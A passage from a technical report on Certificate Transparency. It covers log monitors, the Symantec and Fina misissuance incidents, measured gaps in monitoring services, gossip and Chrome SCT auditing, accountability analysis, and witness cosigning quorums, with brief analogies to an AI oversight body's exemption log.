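A false certificate can go undetected in a public log for months because someone has to read the entry and recognise it as false. Monitors read the entries, but they usually need the domain's owner to recognise a false one.

### What a monitor does

A monitor keeps a list of the logs that browsers accept and visits each one at short intervals. On each visit it goes through the same steps:

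1. It fetches the log's latest signed tree head and checks the operator's signature.
2. It downloads every entry that is new since its last visit.
3. It adds the new entries to its own copy of the tree and checks that the result matches the root hash in the signed tree head. It doesn't need a consistency proof, because it holds all the entries and can compute both the old and the new root hash.
4. It extracts the domain names from each new certificate and adds them to an index.
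5. It compares those names with the ones its users want watched, and sends an alert for each match.

Some services skip the last step and offer only a search page, which the owner has to remember to visit.

Finding every relevant certificate is hard because a monitor has to look beyond exact name matches. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines a complete answer to a search for mail.shop.com as every unexpired certificate for that name and for anything below it, such as eu.mail.shop.com. The monitor should also return certificates for *.shop.com, because browsers accept that wildcard for mail.shop.com. The search should ignore capitalization.

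Even with a perfect match, the monitor can't tell whether the owner asked for the certificate. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring*, the instructions for its alert service, therefore asks customers to check whether their organisation, or a service it uses, requested it.

No reader of an oversight body's log would be in quite the same position as a domain owner. An AI developer knows whether it asked for an exemption but has little reason to complain about one it should not have received. Competitors and the public might want to complain, but they would have to judge the exemption from its log entry.

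### Symantec's test certificates

In 2015, Google asked Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, about a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. It was an Extended Validation certificate, a type Symantec already logged routinely. Symantec replied that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, affecting five organisations. Kathleen Wilson (2015), in *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident*, told Mozilla's security mailing list that this count had followed an "exhaustive review".

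Symantec's initial count was far too low. Google's engineers found several more questionable certificates using only the logs and "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). They shared these with other browser makers on 6 October. On 12 October Symantec announced that it had found another 164 certificates, covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered, so no owner could have received an alert about them.

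Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* dates the practice from April 2009 to September 2015. Some of Symantec's testers could use old tools to obtain certificates without review, and the staff responsible for checking requests did not always check those from colleagues. Symantec maintained that the certificates had never left its network, but Mozilla could not see how this was true, since some were in public logs.

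Google decided it could not rely on Symantec to assess its own failures, and required Symantec to log all its new certificates from 1 June 2016. Sleevi thought wider logging might have exposed the problem sooner.

On 19 January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer published the results of another search of the logs, this time for certificates containing "test" or "example". He had found about 270 suspicious ones, from several CAs. Wilson reproduced Ayer's message in *Symantec*, an entry in Mozilla's bug tracker. Ayer had asked ICANN, which owns example.com, and it confirmed that it had not authorised four certificates for that domain. For the other certificates, he had to rely on inference. Two each covered eleven domains, from test.com to test11.com, most of which belonged to unrelated owners. Many others named an organisation called "test" in the town of "test", Korea.

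In *Symantec Response T*, Medin (2017) reported for Symantec that the company had traced 127 of the certificates to its own CAs. CrossCert, a Korean partner that Symantec allowed to check applicants and issue certificates, had issued all 127. Thirty-one were still valid, and CrossCert had issued the most recent of these the day before Ayer's report. Symantec's software had flagged the requests, but CrossCert's managers had overridden the flags.

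CrossCert's auditors had not noticed either. Their latest review covered July 2015 to June 2016, but CrossCert had issued all 127 certificates before June 2012 or after June 2016. Symantec also learned that the auditors had left some of CrossCert's issuing CAs out of their sample to save money and had not mentioned this in their report. Ayer's search was not limited by date or issuing CA, though it could only find certificates that were in the logs.

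In March 2017 Google proposed to withdraw trust from Symantec's existing certificates (Böck, 2017, *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*). The browser makers then agreed on a gradual removal. Under Mozilla's schedule, Firefox would start rejecting Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016 in May 2018, and would drop Symantec's roots, with some exceptions, in October 2018. Google had required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, so the certificates that Symantec had not been obliged to log would lose trust first. The removal of the roots was planned for about three years after the discovery of the google.com certificate.

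Outsiders twice used the logs to show that Symantec had misissued more certificates than it knew about or admitted. But these certificates were easy to spot because the people who made them had filled them with words like "test". An attacker would make a false certificate look ordinary, and only the domain's owner could be expected to recognise it.

### Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1

Even an owner that runs a monitor can miss a false certificate. Cloudflare operates a public DNS resolver at the address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to translate domain names into numerical internet addresses. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025. Anyone with a matching private key and the ability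 to divert traffic could have impersonated the resolver to devices that trusted Fina.

Fina said it had made the certificates for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong address. It revoked five within 33 minutes of issuing them. The other seven stayed valid for periods ranging from about nine days to more than three months.

The first public notice in Cloudflare's timeline is a post on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025, 561 days after the first certificate. At DigiNotar, where someone was using a false certificate on a large scale, the equivalent delay was 49 days.

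Someone reported the certificates to Cloudflare through its security reporting programme on 2 September, and a second report followed early on 3 September. Cloudflare's staff mistriaged both. They began to act after a message appeared on a public mailing list later that morning, and declared an incident at 12:08 UTC. The same day, Youfu Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, published details of three certificates that were still valid. Fina revoked them the next morning.

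Cloudflare runs a log of its own and sells services to customers whom it alerts about new certificates, so it was unusually well placed to notice. It admitted three failures:

- Its monitoring system did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1.
- It had not filtered its alerts well enough, and its staff could not keep up with reviewing them by hand.
- Because there were so many irrelevant alerts, it had not turned on alerting for all its domains.

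Fixing the software alone might therefore not have been enough, because an alert about 1.1.1.1 would have joined a backlog of alerts that nobody was keeping up with.

Few browser users were at risk. Microsoft and a trust service provider in the European Union included Fina in their root stores, but Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not trust it by default. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it could not rule out misuse because it cannot reliably detect interception between users and its servers. It also could not verify Fina's statement that the private keys had never left Fina's systems and had since been destroyed.

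Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one" because most DNS programs, unlike the main browsers, accept certificates without proof of logging. If Fina had left the certificates out of the logs, those programs would still have accepted them, and monitors would have had nothing to find.

When readers of the mailing list where Zhang had posted looked further into Fina, they found more wrongly issued certificates. By the end of the next day they had pointed out one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and others for private network addresses and for names containing spaces. Anyone could have found these earlier. The certificates for 1.1.1.1 also listed names such as test1.hr and testssl.hr, so a search like Ayer's in 2017 would probably have found them.

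### Who runs the monitors and who pays

Cloudflare has the resources to read every log, but a small shop usually doesn't. Li, Lin and colleagues calculated in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019) that the smallest set of logs that covered Chrome's requirements grew by 5 million entries, or 28 GB, a day in the second half of 2018. Sun and colleagues put the volume at about 15 million new records a day in 2022. The shop would have to process all of this to find perhaps a handful of certificates for its own domain. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) attributes the rise of monitoring services to this burden.

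Sun and colleagues identified twelve such services. Six offered searches: Censys, crt.sh, Entrust, Facebook, Google and SSLMate. Google had suspended its service by the time their paper appeared.

Most domain owners who use these services pay little or nothing. The CA Sectigo maintains crt.sh. When Li and colleagues ran their tests, Censys allowed 250 free searches a month and sold a plan with 25,000. SSLMate charges extra to search domains with very many certificates. Cloudflare offers alerts to its customers but leaves them off by default. Companies whose main business is something else therefore bear much of the cost, and they can stop paying it.

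Some companies that run monitors also have an interest in what the monitors find. In its 2017 account of the CrossCert affair, Symantec listed among its safeguards a monitor that it offered to its own customers. A customer who relied on it would have depended on Symantec to report its own mistakes.

People who investigate CAs depend on the same few services. *Test Certificates* (Rowley, 2017) describes how DigiCert, after Ayer's report, used crt.sh to look for similar problems among CAs under its own roots and found 28 improper certificates issued by Verizon. Cloudflare also relied on crt.sh during the Fina incident, even though it had its own monitor. A gap in crt.sh's records could therefore mislead many investigators at once.

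A domain owner whose monitor misses a certificate may have no remedy. In *Reliability of Monitors*, a mailing-list thread begun by Kimura (2023), Matt Palmer argued that any remedy depends on the contract, and that users have no legitimate complaint about an incomplete list if the service never promised a complete one. Treitz and Künnemann propose receipts that would at least let an owner prove that a hired monitor had failed to raise an alarm.

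### How many certificates the services missed

Li and colleagues tested five search services in October 2018 and January 2019. They chose 6,000 websites, including the 1,000 most popular, and asked each service for all valid certificates for each site. Nobody has a complete list to compare the answers with, so they combined the answers of all five services and counted the certificates each one lacked. A certificate that all five missed would not appear in the results.

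Sun and colleagues used much the same method in 2020, with 4,000 domains, six services and daily searches over 52 days. Repeating the searches let them distinguish certificates that a service sometimes failed to return from those it never returned.

| Service | Missed for the top 1,000 sites (2018) | Missed for sites ranked 500,001 to 1 million (2019) | Missed at least once in 52 days (2020) | Never returned in 52 days (2020) |
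|---|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 0.8% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Censys | 12.6% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 0.9% | 32.2% | 0% |
| Google | 52.3% | 6.7% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 6.0% | 65.7% | 39.9% |
| Entrust | Not tested | Not tested | 64.5% | 53.7% |

The first two columns of figures come from Li and colleagues, and the last two follow from Sun and colleagues' counts. The services did much better for less popular sites, which averaged about eight certificates each, compared with 389 for the top 1,000.

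SSLMate's 47.1% is doubtful. Ayer founded SSLMate, so he has an interest, but his objections in Kimura's thread are specific. He says that Li's team read only the first page of multi-page results and counted precertificates as missing when SSLMate had deliberately returned the matching final certificates instead. According to Ayer, the researchers adopted some of his corrections but could not show him one missing certificate that met the browsers' logging rules. The 2020 data partly support him. SSLMate returned every certificate at some point during the 52 days, and for about 79% of those it missed at least once, it had reported an internal error, so an owner would have known to search again.

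In a smaller test, Li and colleagues obtained 102 certificates for their own domains, which gave them a complete list to check the services against. Four services returned all 102, each within eight hours of logging. Facebook's monitor was still missing 21 about four weeks later, although it was reading the logs that contained them.

Many of the causes were ordinary software faults. Censys and Google were missing entries from particular days, probably because an interruption had stopped them from collecting or processing those entries and they had not gone back for them. Facebook lost certificates when it split long results into pages. Entrust returned no more than 5,000 certificates for a domain, and its search was case-sensitive, so it found none of the 1,428 certificates in the 2020 trial whose names mixed capital and small letters. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit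 this by requesting a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", which someone searching Entrust for www.facebook.com would not see.

Monitors can also be late to show a certificate. Log operators usually add a certificate within minutes, so Sun and colleagues attribute most of the delay to the monitors. Nearly all the late certificates appeared within two days at SSLMate and Google, within six days at crt.sh and within 15 days at Censys. Some took 51 days at Entrust. Typical delays were much shorter. *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* (2022) reports that Censys found the median certificate well within the logs' maximum merge delay, though it took longer for Cloudflare's logs than for most others.

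These figures are a poor guide to the services in 2026, since the later trial took place in 2020. Both teams also tested searches, so their results provide little direct evidence about the alerts many owners rely on.

### Too many alerts

Cloudflare tells its customers that most alerts are routine. Site owners renew their certificates, and their hosting companies order new ones, often without telling them. The resulting alerts look much like an alert about a wrongly issued certificate.

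Experts also flag permitted certificates by mistake. When Rowley reported the Verizon certificates, he attached a second list of suspicious test certificates. Ten minutes later he told readers to ignore it, because it included certificates marked "For testing purpose only", a label that the rules allowed. According to Medin, most of Symantec's warning flags were also false alarms that staff cleared after checking, so CrossCert's overrides would not have stood out.

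The number of routine alerts will grow. CAs and browser makers have agreed that new certificates will be valid for at most 47 days from March 2029, so a site will have to replace each certificate about eight times a year.

A domain owner can reduce the number of alerts by keeping a list of the certificates it has ordered and having software compare each new log entry with it. Cloudflare already leaves out alerts for certificates that it obtains on a customer's behalf. An owner who did the same for every CA would only need to look at certificates missing from its list. Keeping the list complete is hard in a large organisation, because different departments and outside suppliers may order certificates for the same domain.

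## Catching a log that hides entries or shows different versions

Monitors can only find the false certificates that log operators show them. An operator who wants to help an intruder can sign an SCT and never add the certificate to the log, or show the victims a different version of the log. Either way, the evidence is initially on a victim's computer, and someone has to get it to a person who can recognise it.

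### An SCT for a certificate that never appears

Suppose an intruder has taken over a CA and wants to read the traffic between a bank and its customers. Two log operators have agreed to help, or the intruder has stolen their signing keys.

1. The CA signs a precertificate that binds the bank's domain to the intruder's public key, and each log operator returns an SCT without adding the precertificate to its tree.
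2. The intruder diverts a customer's connection and presents the finished certificate, which her browser accepts.
3. The merge delay passes. The bank's monitor downloads every new entry from both logs and finds nothing.

The intruder can choose which two operators to use. Treitz and Künnemann therefore conclude that all but one of the operators a browser trusts must be honest, or at least not working together.

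Consistency proofs don't help here, since the operators never altered or removed an entry. The only evidence is the certificate and its SCTs. Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter warn in *Gossiping in CT* (2018) that even someone who holds an SCT may not realise what has happened. If she asks for an inclusion proof, the operator can return an error, which she may mistake for a temporary fault. She also can't prove to anyone else that the operator refused, because a refusal can look the same as a network failure.

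She has a stronger case if the operator still publishes the log's entries. An auditor, or anyone else, can download every entry covered by a signed tree head dated after the merge delay has passed, check that the entries produce the signed root hash, and show that the promised certificate isn't among them.

### One tree for the victim and another for the monitors

If browsers demanded inclusion proofs, the operators would have to put the false certificate in a tree, but they could build a separate tree for the victim. Suppose a log has a million entries at noon and receives 500 more by one o'clock. The operators make two trees of 1,000,500 entries, identical except that one contains the false certificate in place of a genuine one, and sign a tree head for each. They send the victim's browser the tree head for the tree with the false certificate, along with a valid inclusion proof, and send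 the monitors the other tree head and its entries.

The operator has to keep the victim and the monitors apart from then on, because no consistency proof connects the victim's tree to any later version of the public one. Or the operator can abandon the victim's tree after the attack and return errors for any further queries about it.

To show different versions of the log, the operator must know who is asking. Treitz and Künnemann point out that this may be easy, since a browser would ask about one certificate while a monitor downloads all the entries. They suggest that monitors could also request inclusion proofs for each certificate they know, so that their requests look more like a browser's.

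The major browsers don't request inclusion proofs, so an intruder today can use the simpler first attack. A split view would matter more under Merkle Tree Certificates, where the browser receives a proof.

Comparing the victim's tree head with the public one is enough to expose the operator. Gossip is the exchange of such evidence among people who would otherwise each see only one version.

### Three ways to gossip

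Nordberg and colleagues drafted three gossip methods for the IETF. They wanted to spread information about logs without revealing which websites people visit.

In SCT feedback, the browser keeps the certificates and SCTs it receives from a website and sends them back to that site on later visits. During the attack on the bank, the customer's browser would send them to the intruder, so it sends them more than once, assuming that the interception will end and the bank's real server will eventually receive them. The bank can then see a certificate it never ordered and pass it to auditors who check the logs.

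The bank learns little about the customer from this, because it already knows that she visits its site. But the timing of a report can reveal more. The *AD Review* of the draft's previous version described a user who visits a site in one place and later opens her browser in another. If the browser sends its stored SCTs even though she hasn't visited the site again, the site can link the two locations. The 2018 version of the draft forbids sending feedback in the background.

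SCT feedback only works for websites that install software to receive it. Nordberg and colleagues estimated that a server handling 10,000 domains would need only 732 MB of storage. But they expected that some sites would never install the software, and if SCT feedback were the only detection method, an intruder could attack those sites' visitors without risk of detection.

In the second method, signed tree head (STH) pollution, browsers leave STHs at the websites they visit and pick up those left by earlier visitors. Auditors also collect STHs and ask each log operator for a consistency proof between the collected STHs and the log's latest one. If an STH from the victim's version reaches an auditor, the operator cannot provide that proof.

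A signed tree head describes the whole log, so it does not reveal which site the browser visited. But a rare one could identify a user, because a log operator could sign a tree head for one person and recognise her wherever it turned up. Browsers therefore ignore tree heads more than 14 days old and logs that issue more than one an hour, which leaves at most 336 per log in circulation. Two websites working together might still recognise a visitor from an unusual combination of tree heads. Nordberg and colleagues thought that nobody could measure this risk without real data.

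Pollination has a more serious privacy problem because the browser still has to request an inclusion proof for the bank's certificate, which reveals the visit. The draft suggests sending the request through the DNS or through Tor, a network that hides who is asking. But it acknowledges that ordinary DNS requests are unencrypted, so some users would turn proof requests off. Their browsers could still pass tree heads along, but this would not protect those users.

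In the third and simplest method, the browser sends its certificates, SCTs and tree heads directly to an auditor that the user has chosen to trust. This gives the auditor the user's browsing history, so Nordberg and colleagues expected it to be the rarest method. It suits a company that already inspects its own network traffic, or a program that visits websites automatically.

An intruder who controls the victim's internet connection could try to block any of these reports. The draft recommends sending them over the same connection as ordinary browsing, so that the intruder cannot block them without disrupting browsing. An intruder might also flood a website or browser with other data until it deletes the evidence. To prevent this for tree heads, the draft proposes keeping all the recent ones, which would take less than 7 MB for 20 logs.

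### Why browsers did not adopt them

Melinda Shore, co-chair of the working group that produced the draft *Gossiping in CT*, wrote on its IETF page that nobody disagreed with the substance but few people showed much interest. She said several implementations were in progress, but she had heard of no vendor that planned to deploy one. The draft expired in July 2018, and the IETF later marked it dead.

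Shore did not record the vendors' reasons. In *Think Global, Act Local*, Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) attribute the failure of gossip proposals in general to their practical demands. Some required large changes to the internet's infrastructure, some required many parties to communicate, and others relied on blockchains. Treitz and Künnemann add that browsers have no standard way to contact one another, and that home routers and firewalls often make users hard to reach. Nordberg and colleagues had avoided this problem by routing gossip through websites, but that required website owners to cooperate.

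Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed moving the exchange from browsers to a small group of witnesses, who check each new checkpoint against the last one they accepted and sign it if the two are consistent. A client accepts a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it. In a simulation of Certificate Transparency with a network delay of 100 milliseconds, enough witnesses accepted a checkpoint in about half a second. The scheme can stop a victim from accepting a split view, but it exposes an unkept SCT only if someone also checks that the certificate is in the tree.

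An oversight body would avoid the worst of these privacy problems because its log would be small. Anyone checking an exemption could download the whole log without revealing which exemption interested them. They could then compare its root hash with the one other readers had received.

### Chrome's SCT auditing

Google adopted a design close to the trusted auditor, with Google as the auditor. The 2020 design covers Chrome users who have agreed to share extra data for security purposes. When Chrome accepts a certificate it hasn't seen before, it decides at random whether to send the certificate and its SCTs to Google, which then checks whether the log operators have kept their promises. Chrome remembers its decision for each certificate, so it doesn't decide again when the user returns to a site that uses the same one.

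DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, announced a plan to extend the checks to everyone who had not turned off Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous sites. He described the method as "more (but not perfectly)" privacy-preserving. He confirmed in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (2023) that Chrome does no auditing for people who turn off Safe Browsing.

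Chrome's engineers explained the extended method to Lehmkuhl, a doctoral student, in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (2024). Chrome selects about one connection in 10,000 and picks one of the certificate's SCTs at random. If the SCT is on Google's list of up to 1,024 popular SCTs, Chrome does nothing more. Otherwise it sends Google part of a hash that identifies the SCT, and Google returns the matching entries it knows from the logs. Chrome sends a full report only if the SCT is missing from the reply. Each copy of Chrome can send at most three full reports in its lifetime.

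Looking up part of a hash should leave Google unsure which site the user visited, because many SCTs share that part. Lehmkuhl objected that most of those SCTs belong to sites that hardly anyone visits. In a recent study, over 95% of page loads went to the million most popular domains. Taking this into account, he calculated that Google could usually narrow the possibilities to two. DeBlasio accepted that the team had overlooked this, but considered the loss of privacy small. Chrome makes few lookups and sends no login details with them, though Google sees the user's IP address.

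### The chance of detection

Treitz and Künnemann give a formula for how likely this sampling is to detect an attack. If each participating browser reports a certificate with probability p, and the intruder presents false certificates to n such browsers, the chance that at least one reports it is

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With p at 1 in 10,000, an attack on 100 participating users has a 1% chance of producing a report:

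```
1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 0.01
```

For 10,000 users the chance is 63%. The false DigiNotar certificate for Google's subdomains affected roughly 300,000 internet addresses. If one in ten of those addresses had belonged to someone with a participating browser, the chance would have been about 95%.

These figures hold only if the reports get through. Google acknowledges in its design that an intruder could block them while the victim remained on a network the intruder controlled, or first watch people's traffic to identify and avoid those who had opted in. Thompson (2020) proposed in *Retrying and persisting SCT audit reports* that Chrome resend reports that fail.

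DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that the system was not effective against a targeted attack but worked well for finding unintended failures by log operators. It had recently detected SCTs that the operator of the Sabre 2025h1 log had failed to honour in time. To have a 95% chance of detecting an attack on 100 people, Chrome would have to check about 3% of certificates, roughly 300 times as many as it does now. DeBlasio said Lehmkuhl's finding about popular sites would rule out increasing the sampling rate under the present scheme.

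Lehmkuhl suggested using private information retrieval, a type of cryptography that lets someone look up an entry in a database without revealing which one. Chrome could then check more certificates without revealing more about its users. He proposed checking one connection in 2,500 for the least-visited sites, which account for 5% of page loads. This would quadruple the coverage of those sites and increase the total number of checks by about 15%.

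Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues reviewed many private auditing methods in *SoK* (2022) and found important limitations in many of them. Methods have improved since then. In *SCT Auditing*, Heimberger reports new forms of private information retrieval and notes that the newer static logs make lookups easier because they give each certificate a sequence number. DeBlasio still saw little benefit in a private auditing method unless it could detect a single false certificate with high probability.

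### What each design can prove

Exposing a log operator doesn't necessarily expose the CA that signed the false certificate. Treitz and Künnemann studied who could be identified under each design, using Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. In their model, the attacker controls the network but cannot forge signatures or break the hash function. CAs, log operators and monitors may each be dishonest, alone or together, and any number of them can take part.

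They wanted to prove a property they call accountable authenticity. If a browser accepts a false certificate and someone runs the design's check on it, the evidence must identify everyone whose misconduct caused the deception and implicate no one innocent. The check depends on the domain's real owner telling the monitor which certificates are genuine. They also asked whether the evidence would identify an operator whose log lacked a certificate it should contain.

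| Design | Whose honesty outsiders rely on to identify a guilty CA | Can an honest monitor identify a dishonest log operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Certificate Transparency | The monitor and the log operators | No |
| Gossip of signed tree heads | The monitor and the log operators | Yes |
| SCT auditing | The monitor | Yes |
| SCT auditing with monitor receipts | No CA, log operator or monitor | Yes |

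Plain Certificate Transparency fails if the log operators hide a false certificate, an attack that Tamarin found automatically. If the operators are honest, the monitor finds the certificate and the signatures show which certificate authority (CA) is to blame. A root CA often authorises other CAs to sign on its behalf and must list them in a public database, so outsiders can blame the root CA if the signer is missing.

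SCT auditing removes the need for honest log operators because the monitor receives the certificate from the browser. The monitor can show the CA's signature on a certificate that the domain's owner never approved. It can also compare the SCTs with the logs and identify any operator who failed to log the certificate as promised.

Gossip of signed tree heads exposes a split view, but it doesn't give the monitor the hidden certificate. Suppose an operator proves to a browser that a certificate is in the log, then gives the monitor a version of the log without it. The monitor can show that the two tree heads conflict and blame the operator, but the missing certificate might have been genuine. A dishonest operator could create this conflict without the CA's involvement, making an honest CA look suspicious.

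This limit applies to only part of what Nordberg and colleagues proposed. Treitz and Künnemann modelled the exchange of tree heads, but SCT feedback and the trusted auditor also pass on certificates. Nordberg and colleagues had noted that a conflicting tree head may not reveal whom the operator was attacking, and that identifying the target for certain requires SCT feedback.

Treitz and Künnemann conclude that what a system makes public determines whom it can hold responsible. Signed tree heads can show that a log operator presented conflicting versions, and SCTs can show that it broke a promise to log a certificate. Only the full certificate, including the CA's signature, can show that the CA signed something false. If an oversight body published only a hash of each exemption, outsiders might catch it changing the log, but they could not show that an official had granted an improper exemption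 until someone produced the signed document.

An earlier analysis by Wrótniak and colleagues found that Certificate Transparency does provide accountability. Treitz and Künnemann explain that this analysis used a narrower definition, which required identifying only one responsible party, and that party had to be a CA. Their own model assumes that the tree's proofs are sound and leaves out certificate revocation. It also assumes that browsers and monitors have secure connections to the logs. Otherwise, an attacker could replay an honest operator's old reply to make an entry appear to be missing.

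The results for SCT auditing apply only to certificates that someone audits, and Chrome audits only a small sample. The results also depend on an honest monitor. In practice that monitor is Google, which runs some of the logs it checks and decides which logs Chrome trusts. A bank can run its own monitor of the public logs, but it does not receive the SCTs that Chrome users report.

### Receipts from the monitor

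A dishonest monitor can receive a false certificate and say nothing. If the bank later discovers the certificate, the monitor can claim never to have seen it.

Treitz and Künnemann added signed receipts to their model of SCT auditing to deal with this. When a browser sends a certificate to the monitor, the monitor sends back a signed statement that it received the certificate. The browser can refuse to continue without this receipt. If the bank obtains the receipt and recognises the certificate as false, it can show that the monitor had the certificate and should have raised an alarm. They used Tamarin to confirm that, with this addition, the evidence would identify the guilty parties even if the CA, the log operators and the monitor were all dishonest.

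Getting the receipt to the bank is hard, however. The customer's browser cannot safely send it to the bank's website, because an intruder impersonating the bank would receive it instead. Treitz and Künnemann think it more realistic for the bank to pose as a customer occasionally and test whether its monitor responds. Ordinary browsers would still have to demand receipts, because otherwise the monitor could treat any request for one as a sign of a test.

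The receipt also does not show whether the monitor raised an alarm. The model treats the bank's statement on this as true. In a real dispute, the monitor could claim it had sent a warning, but it would need a signed acknowledgement from the bank to prove it. Treitz and Künnemann describe receipts as a demonstration that monitors can be held accountable, and say they have not worked out the details needed for a real system.

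## Witness signatures and proofs checked before use

Gossip and SCT auditing can uncover evidence only after a browser has accepted a certificate. Witness cosigning requires the log operator to show each new checkpoint to several outside parties and collect their signatures before users' software will accept the checkpoint.

### The original proposal

Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, proposed witness signatures for any authority whose own signature many computers trust, such as a CA, a log operator or a distributor of software updates. They had in mind an attacker who has stolen the authority's key and also controls the victim's internet access. Checking afterwards may be useless against this attacker, because a false software update can install malware that disables the check.

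In one proposal, an authority sends each statement to a group of witnesses before releasing it and attaches their signatures. The program that relies on the statement, called the client, rejects it unless enough witnesses, such as half, have signed. To get a false statement accepted, an attacker must either control that many witnesses or show the statement to an honest one, who may publish it. The client checks the signatures without contacting anyone, so the check doesn't reveal what its user is looking at.

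Syta and colleagues designed their prototype, CoSi, for very large groups of witnesses. It passes signatures up a tree of witnesses and combines them into one, typically smaller than 100 bytes. In a test with simulated network delays, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. Today's systems use far fewer witnesses and attach their signatures separately. Seven 64-byte signatures take up 448 bytes, while seven quantum-resistant ML-DSA-44 signatures take up about 17 KB.

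### How a witness signs

The Community Cryptography Specification Project (C2SP) publishes the specifications that most newer witnesses follow. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* covers the exchange between log and witness, and *Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines what the witness's signature means. Suppose the last checkpoint a witness signed for a log covered three entries, and the log now has seven.

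1. The log operator signs a checkpoint for seven entries. It sends this to the witness with the old size, three, and a consistency proof between the two sizes.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature, using the public key it has on file for that log.
3. It compares the old size with the last checkpoint it signed. If they differ, it refuses and replies with the size it has on record, so that the operator can send the right proof.
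4. It uses the proof to check that the new tree only adds entries to the one it signed before. If the two trees are the same size, their root hashes must be identical.
5. It saves the new checkpoint and then returns its own signature, called a cosignature, with the current time.

The operator contacts all its witnesses at once and publishes the checkpoint when enough have signed. In his directory of encryption keys, Valsorda found that this added less than a second.

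A witness must finish checking and saving one checkpoint before it starts on another from the same log. Otherwise it might process checkpoints for five and seven entries at the same time, save the larger, and then overwrite it with the smaller. It would then have no record covering the last two entries, and the operator could replace them without the witness detecting the change.

A single cosignature doesn't show that the log has behaved well since it began, because it may be the first one the witness ever made. Niels Möller, who works on the Sigsum logging project, reads a cosignature as three claims by the witness: that it has seen this tree, that it has seen no newer one from this log, and that the tree includes every entry from the log that the witness has ever cosigned. The client mainly needs the first claim. A monitor also needs the last one, so that it can get everything the witness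 has cosigned from the log by downloading the whole tree.

### How many witnesses must misbehave

An honest witness won't sign two checkpoints that conflict. Suppose there are N witnesses, and both clients and monitors require signatures from a quorum of q. To show a victim one tree and the monitors another, the operator needs q signatures on each checkpoint, or 2q in total. If m witnesses sign both, the number of different witnesses involved is 2q − m. This can't be more than N, so

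```
m ≥ 2q − N
```

With ten witnesses and a quorum of seven, the operator can get quorums to sign two conflicting trees only if at least four witnesses misbehave. If the quorum is five, the operator could do this with ten honest witnesses by showing one tree to five of them and a different tree to the other five.

A higher quorum makes the log easier to disrupt, because clients reject new checkpoints when too few witnesses are online. If a log has N witnesses and must withstand f that are dishonest or offline, the quorum q can be at most N − f, and 2q − N must be at least f + 1. Both conditions can hold only if N is at least 3f + 1, a figure Syta and colleagues take from earlier research on systems with dishonest members. A log with ten witnesses can therefore withstand three such witnesses, but only with a quorum of seven.

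Clients and monitors can use different quorums, but they need some witnesses in common. Möller pointed out that if the two groups trusted entirely separate witnesses, the log could show each set of witnesses a different tree and nobody would notice. If clients require c signatures and monitors require d from the same N witnesses, at least c + d − N witnesses must sign both the checkpoint clients accept and the one monitors accept.

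| Witnesses | Client's quorum | Monitor's quorum | Witnesses that must misbehave for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline before clients reject new checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The second row is Valsorda's example of a log that has to keep working through many outages. Clients accept three signatures out of ten, so monitors must periodically see at least eight. Even then, one dishonest witness is enough for a split view. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* marks how monitors should get the additional signatures as "TBD". It suggests that some logs could collect them in the background, while others might need witnesses to deal with monitors directly.

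The last row is the policy Valsorda chose for his own directory. Its three witnesses belong to Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad, and Valsorda's own company, Geomys, which also runs the log. Because the policy requires only two of the three signatures, one witness colluding with the log is enough to create a split view, though Valsorda writes that it would take a quorum. An intruder who stole Geomys's log and witness keys could show Google's witness one tree and Mullvad's another, and use the Geomys witness to sign both. That risk is tolerable in a demonstration, but an oversight body should count any witness it controls as dishonest when it works out how many signatures to require.

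Möller also suggested that a witness hide its identity until the operator had committed to a checkpoint, so that the operator couldn't choose which tree to show it. An early Sigsum design made this possible because witnesses fetched checkpoints from the log. Under C2SP's protocol, the operator contacts the witnesses, so it already knows their identities.

### Catching an old checkpoint

Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp* (2021) explains how a monitor can miss a false entry even when it shares witnesses with every client. Suppose the witnesses sign a checkpoint each day and the false entry goes into the log on Thursday. An attacker who controls the monitor's connection keeps sending it Wednesday's checkpoint, which still has valid signatures, while clients accept the false entry because it is in Thursday's checkpoint. The log and its witnesses have signed nothing inconsistent, so the monitor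 could not prove misconduct even if it later found the entry.

Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) records a disagreement about the remedy. Martin Hutchinson of Google thought monitors should look for checkpoints from several sources, and that any date could come from the log itself. Rasmus Dahlberg of Sigsum replied that accepting a date nobody else had checked meant trusting the log, and that requiring monitors to search for checkpoints was a large burden and easy to get wrong.

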